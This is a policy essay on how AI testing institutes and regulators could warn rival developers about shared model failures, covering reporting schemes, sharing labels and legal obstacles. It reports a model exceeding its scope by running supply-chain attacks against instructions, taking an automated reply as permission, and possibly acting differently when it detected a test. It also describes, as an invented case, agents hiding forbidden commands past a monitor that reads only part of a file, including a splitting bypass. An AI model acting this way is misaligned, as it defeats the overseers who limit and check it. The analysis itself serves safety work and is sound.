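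Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

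Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Any developer whose agents send questions to an unattended inbox could design a test for this behavior.

OpenAI's own tests had been more reassuring. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehavior and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, because the tests put the models in very different situations. But a developer who had seen only OpenAI's results would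 have had little reason to expect those of the other test.

AISI concluded that "information from prior incidents is a valuable tool for assessing model behaviour". It said testers also need to find failures that earlier models never had, a problem that remains unsolved. It warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

This is the clearest known case of an institute testing one developer's model for a failure seen mostly in a competitor's. OpenAI could learn how its model behaved without AISI telling it anything confidential about Mythos 5. Other developers had to wait for publication. Socket had described the evaluation by September 4, and AISI's own report followed on September 28. That report gives rates only for OpenAI's models, so Google or Anthropic would have had to run similar tests to learn about their own.

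In December AISI published another result about named OpenAI models, this time with a warning. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The simulated company had no human defenders, and some protections were off. The agency cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened network. It addressed the warning to possible victims, much as the FDA writes to hospitals. Rival developers could read the result, but the warning wasn't about faults in their models.

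### Voluntary reports to the US institute

The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), may soon receive incident reports as well as run tests. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the new name follows an executive order that tells agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

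On October 16, 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the resulting actions count as instructed, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition therefore covers many failures that the CVE system leaves out because no attacker is involved.

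The agencies ask developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and an NSA center. They also ask them to tell the public where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If developers cooperate, CAISSI will have reports from several competitors and the means to test other models for the same fault, a combination that Cal OES lacks. But no developer has to report, and The Vanguard USA's description of the reporting stage includes no step in which the government tells other developers.

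### The case for and against direct warnings

An institute that tests several developers' models can notice that two of them share a weakness when neither company could know this. It can also test a developer's model for a flaw before sending a warning, so it would send fewer useless warnings than an agency that has only one firm's report. It could send these warnings privately, as software vulnerability coordinators do during an embargo.

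Testing the second developer's model would often be better than sending that developer a warning. The developer would get a result about its own product, and the institute would have less confidential information to protect. But the institute would need access to the model. CAISI's announcements of 2024 and May 2026 name five developers. Meta is not among them, although one of Meta's models broke into an outside system during testing. An institute without access to a developer's closed models could still send it a warning.

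The main argument against direct warnings is that an institute could lose the access it depends on. A developer that expected its weaknesses to reach competitors, even without its name attached, might stop sharing prototypes and internal documents. The institute would then find fewer flaws. Anthropic says deeper access helped the government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

AISI has particular reason to worry about losing access to models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. That month AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said that a country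 relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The institutes don't appear to have said publicly whether they would warn a competitor directly. AISI described its general approach in October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), writing that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It plans to develop best practice with them instead.

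So far, AISI hasn't clearly lost access to models because of what it published. It named OpenAI's model in August, reported on Astra in September, and had results for GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5.1 applied to everyone outside the United States, so it is poor evidence of retaliation. However, OpenAI may have agreed to what AISI published. A company might react differently if an institute told a competitor about an unfixed flaw without asking first.

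Developers could agree in advance to let an institute send anonymized warnings to other developers. CAISI has renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic once, so it could ask for such a clause. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models and to strengthen CAISI to do it. If Congress made the testing compulsory, CAISI could warn a developer's rivals without risking its access to that developer's models.

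## What a warning to competing AI developers could contain

To decide whether to spend a day on a warning about a rival's model, an engineer needs to know what failed and under which conditions, how to test for the same failure, what reduced it, and how sure the sender is.

Arnold and Llerena list the questions they wanted answered about the Hugging Face attack. Several would matter to a competitor, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how their safeguards differed from those of public models. With the answers, a competitor could tell whether its own tests resemble the one that went wrong. Other questions, such as how quickly OpenAI alerted the victims, help a regulator judge the company but give a competitor nothing to test. A warning can leave these out, so it can be much shorter than a good incident report.

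### One notice at three levels of detail

Suppose a developer uses AI agents to write code inside the company. A second model monitors the agents and blocks commands that break the rules, but it reads only the beginning of very long files. Some agents start putting forbidden commands after thousands of words of harmless comments, past the point where the monitor stops reading. Engineers notice before anything goes wrong, and the developer reports the near miss. A public body decides that other developers may have the same gap and writes three notices, all invented here.

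The first is for the public:

> In one company's internal work, AI agents hid forbidden commands from the software that monitored them. We know of no harm. If you monitor AI agents, check that your software reads everything they write.

The second goes to all frontier developers:

> In 11 of 400 runs, agents on long coding tasks placed forbidden commands after long blocks of harmless comments, beyond the point where the monitor stopped reading. They nearly always did this after the monitor had blocked an earlier command. You can test your monitor by planting a harmless forbidden command at several depths in a long file. You can then search your records for commands that follow unusually long comments. When the monitor read files in overlapping sections, we saw no hidden commands in 400 runs. We have confirmed the cause at one developer and have not tested other developers' models. Please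 tell us by March 1 whether your monitor has this gap and what you have done about it.

The third goes to one or two named security contacts at each developer:

> The monitor stopped reading after 8,000 words. We attach three transcripts, the task instructions and a script that repeats the test. After the repair, agents can still hide a command by splitting it between two files, which worked in 3 of 50 attempts. We know of no fix for this.

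The public notice tells a hospital or bank what to ask its software supplier, but leaves out the method so readers can't copy it. The second notice leaves out the exact reading limit, the transcripts and the unfixed weakness, none of which an engineer needs for a first test. The third leaves out only the developer's name and how it built its model.

The figures let recipients judge the evidence for themselves. Zero failures in 400 runs suggests a true failure rate below about 1 percent, but only on similar tasks. Admitting that nobody has tested other models is just as useful, because recipients then know that the sender is passing on a suspicion.

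### Trade secrets

A developer may object that such a notice reveals how it builds its models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses this objection with "differential disclosure", in which developers would tell only governments how they train and use their models, but would tell one another about risks, incidents and remedies. An incident report for competitors would describe the dangerous behavior and leave out the model's architecture, computing power, training methods and data. The sample notices leave out these details too, and this removes little useful information.

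Remedies are harder to share than failures. Kolt and colleagues concede that a technique for controlling a model can also count as one of its capabilities, so it isn't clear who should hear about it. A developer might admit that its monitor missed something but refuse to explain the new training method that solved the problem. The sender of the warning could then report only that a remedy exists and how well it worked, which would still tell recipients that the problem can be solved.

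The scheme also has a gap in cybersecurity, where it would send lists of software components and their known flaws only to governments. A shared component is one of the best reasons to expect a shared fault, but developers wouldn't see the lists, so officials would have to compare them and then write to the developers that use the same component.

### Details that would help attackers

The second and third notices would help someone who wanted to slip commands past a monitor. Security teams already handle this problem with embargoes and the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share a message. A British government center devised the labels in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains the standard.

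| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | Sample notice |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody beyond the named recipients | Third |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in its own organization who need to know | Second |
| AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know | |
| GREEN | Peers and partners in its community, but not through public channels | |
| CLEAR | Anyone | First |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the source can add restrictions, and a recipient needs the source's explicit permission to share more widely.

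The *Traffic Light Protocol* label AMBER+STRICT would keep a notice to all frontier developers inside the companies that have to run the test. AMBER would also let a developer tell its clients, and a company that sells access to a chatbot may have thousands. GREEN would let recipients share the notice with their "community", which means the whole cybersecurity and defense community unless the sender defines it.

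The named contact for a RED notice may not be the person who can repair the monitor, so the sender should either also name an engineer or give the contact permission in advance to brief one. The labels also depend on trust, and a recipient that leaks a notice mainly risks being sent less information in the future.

### A reporter that is easy to identify

If a notice went to only six developers, including the one that reported the incident, each of the others would have only five companies to suspect. An unusual test or piece of jargon in the notice could then identify the reporting company. Kolt and colleagues accept that anonymity will sometimes fail for this reason. They would give trusted government bodies the reporting company's name and remove it only from the version that goes to competitors.

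The sender can ask the reporting developer which details would reveal its identity and make those less specific. For example, "about 3 percent of runs" would be as useful to recipients as "11 of 400", and wouldn't match an exact figure the company had published elsewhere. The sender could also wait for a similar report and combine the two, but that would leave other developers exposed in the meantime.

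Developers may also be able to tolerate some exposure. Google kept quiet about its 2026 breaches until a newspaper reported them. That probably served its reputation no better than early disclosure served OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, so company lawyers are wary of meetings where rivals discuss unreleased products. If several developers received the same warning and then all postponed releases, someone might suspect an agreement.

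American companies have some protection when they share information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the sharing of "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures" from antitrust law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It also shields what companies send to the federal government from public records requests. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* adds that companies had a safe harbor from civil liability, and that the law's expiry in 2025 made sharing riskier, especially between private companies.

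Congress has since revived the law for short periods. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that companies can't easily tell whether they can rely on the law. As of November 2026, it was due to expire on December 11. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

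Even a permanent law might not cover every warning about a model. A lawyer could plausibly call hidden commands a cyber threat, but would struggle to say the same of a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. The House bill mentions AI, but mainly as a tool for cybersecurity.

A public body can avoid much of the problem by sending the warning itself, because developers then don't have to exchange anything with one another and each decides alone what to do. The notice should leave out release dates, prices and business plans, which nobody needs for the test.

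### Lawsuits

A company that describes its own failure creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue it. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, said that reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argued in the same article that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of lawsuits, because a company that took part and made improvements could show that it had acted reasonably.

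Jeanmarie's argument holds only for companies that act on what they learn. A developer that receives the sample notice, does nothing and later has the same failure would be in a worse position than if it had never heard of the problem. Some lawyers might therefore prefer that their companies not receive warnings. But the risk of ignoring a warning benefits the public, because it gives recipients a reason to run the test.

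Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries, including aviation, rail and health care. They cite a survey of health care providers in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't force disclosure of the reports, though they may not do so in practice. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, leaving less to report.

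GovAI recommends trying out legal safe harbors for early, candid reports and specifying which data developers must preserve. The two recommendations complement each other, because the safe harbor would give developers less reason to keep poor records and the preservation rule would make it harder to do so. The safe harbor should protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for an attack by being the first to report it.

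### Whether sharing makes reports less candid

A developer may write a vaguer report if it expects competitors to read it. Aviation has dealt with this by having people send candid reports to NASA instead of the regulator, the FAA. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s and regularly sends out information about hazards, so wide sharing and frequent reporting can coexist.

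The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it wasn't working. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, given how hard they compete and how little they disclose about their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs also depend on labor unions, which are rare in the AI industry.

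The aviation system takes reports from individuals, whereas the sample report came from a company. An airline pilot who reports a mistake mainly needs protection from punishment, but a developer also has investors, customers and rivals to consider. An AI scheme could accept reports from individual engineers too, though an employer might easily identify someone who described a failure in detail.

Government testing institutes could collect incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, because they don't regulate developers. But this would work only if they didn't share the reports with the agencies that do.

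### The Frontier Model Forum's position

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wants to keep most early warnings voluntary. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) appeared in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It favors mandatory reports only for precisely defined incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that broad reporting duties would bury serious cases under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. It also warns that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem obliges them to report it to a regulator.

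The concern about volume is reasonable. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, about 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. An authority that required reports of every near miss would need many more staff to read them.

Precise definitions also help. When American rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that their defects concerned safety. But a precise rule can still be too narrow. Some states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. A law could require reports of near misses and still define them precisely, for example as any case in which an agent reached the internet from a closed test.

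The Forum's members already share information voluntarily under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named six members in testimony to Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to design tests or repair safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic published. A year later, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result, but it gave no figures. It also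 announced plans to try sharing with developers outside the Forum.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how, in detail, the agreement is implemented and used. The breaches of 2026 are the best available test. All four developers involved belonged to the Forum, yet the warnings known to have reached them came from public posts and from Irregular. The Forum may have passed on something privately, but no public account mentions a warning from it.

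### Which steps the proposals supply

The table compares four sets of ideas across the six steps of a relay. Wei and Heim discuss options instead of proposing one system, so their column lists the options relevant to each step.

| Step | GovAI | Arnold and Llerena | Wei and Heim | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Mandatory, including near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use | Mandatory, with a much lower threshold than now | Mandatory for severe harm, plus voluntary channels | Mandatory for narrowly defined incidents, voluntary for near misses |
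| Screening | Independent investigation of serious cases | Expert government staff and outside auditors | Local systems filter reports for national ones | Enough staff to handle the reports |
| Generic determination | Not among its recommendations | Not specified | National systems focus on cases with wider lessons | Not specified |
| Message | Lessons shared across the industry | Power to inform the public and vulnerable companies | Sharing between reporting systems | Voluntary exchange |
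| Duty to respond | Repair plan from the developer that failed | None for recipients | None for recipients | None for recipients |
| Check | Follow-up on that developer's repairs | None for recipients | Monitoring of remedies | None for recipients |

GovAI covers the most steps. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker. But its follow-up deals with the developer that had the failure. Arnold and Llerena make the clearest case for telling exposed companies. They argue that the government has already done most of the work once it has the information. They would let officials send a warning where appropriate, but wouldn't require it.

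Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute some of their own. This rewards participation, but it is a bad rule for urgent warnings, because a developer that contributes nothing can still have the same fault, and its users would suffer if nobody told it.

None of these proposals would require a developer that receives a warning to say whether it has the same fault. The second sample notice ends with that question, which most developers could answer in a paragraph. The EU's AI Office could probably ask it formally, while an American testing institute would have to rely on voluntary replies. The answers would also help the sender judge how common the fault is. If every other developer replied that its monitor already read whole files, the sender would learn that it had mistaken one company's error for a general one.
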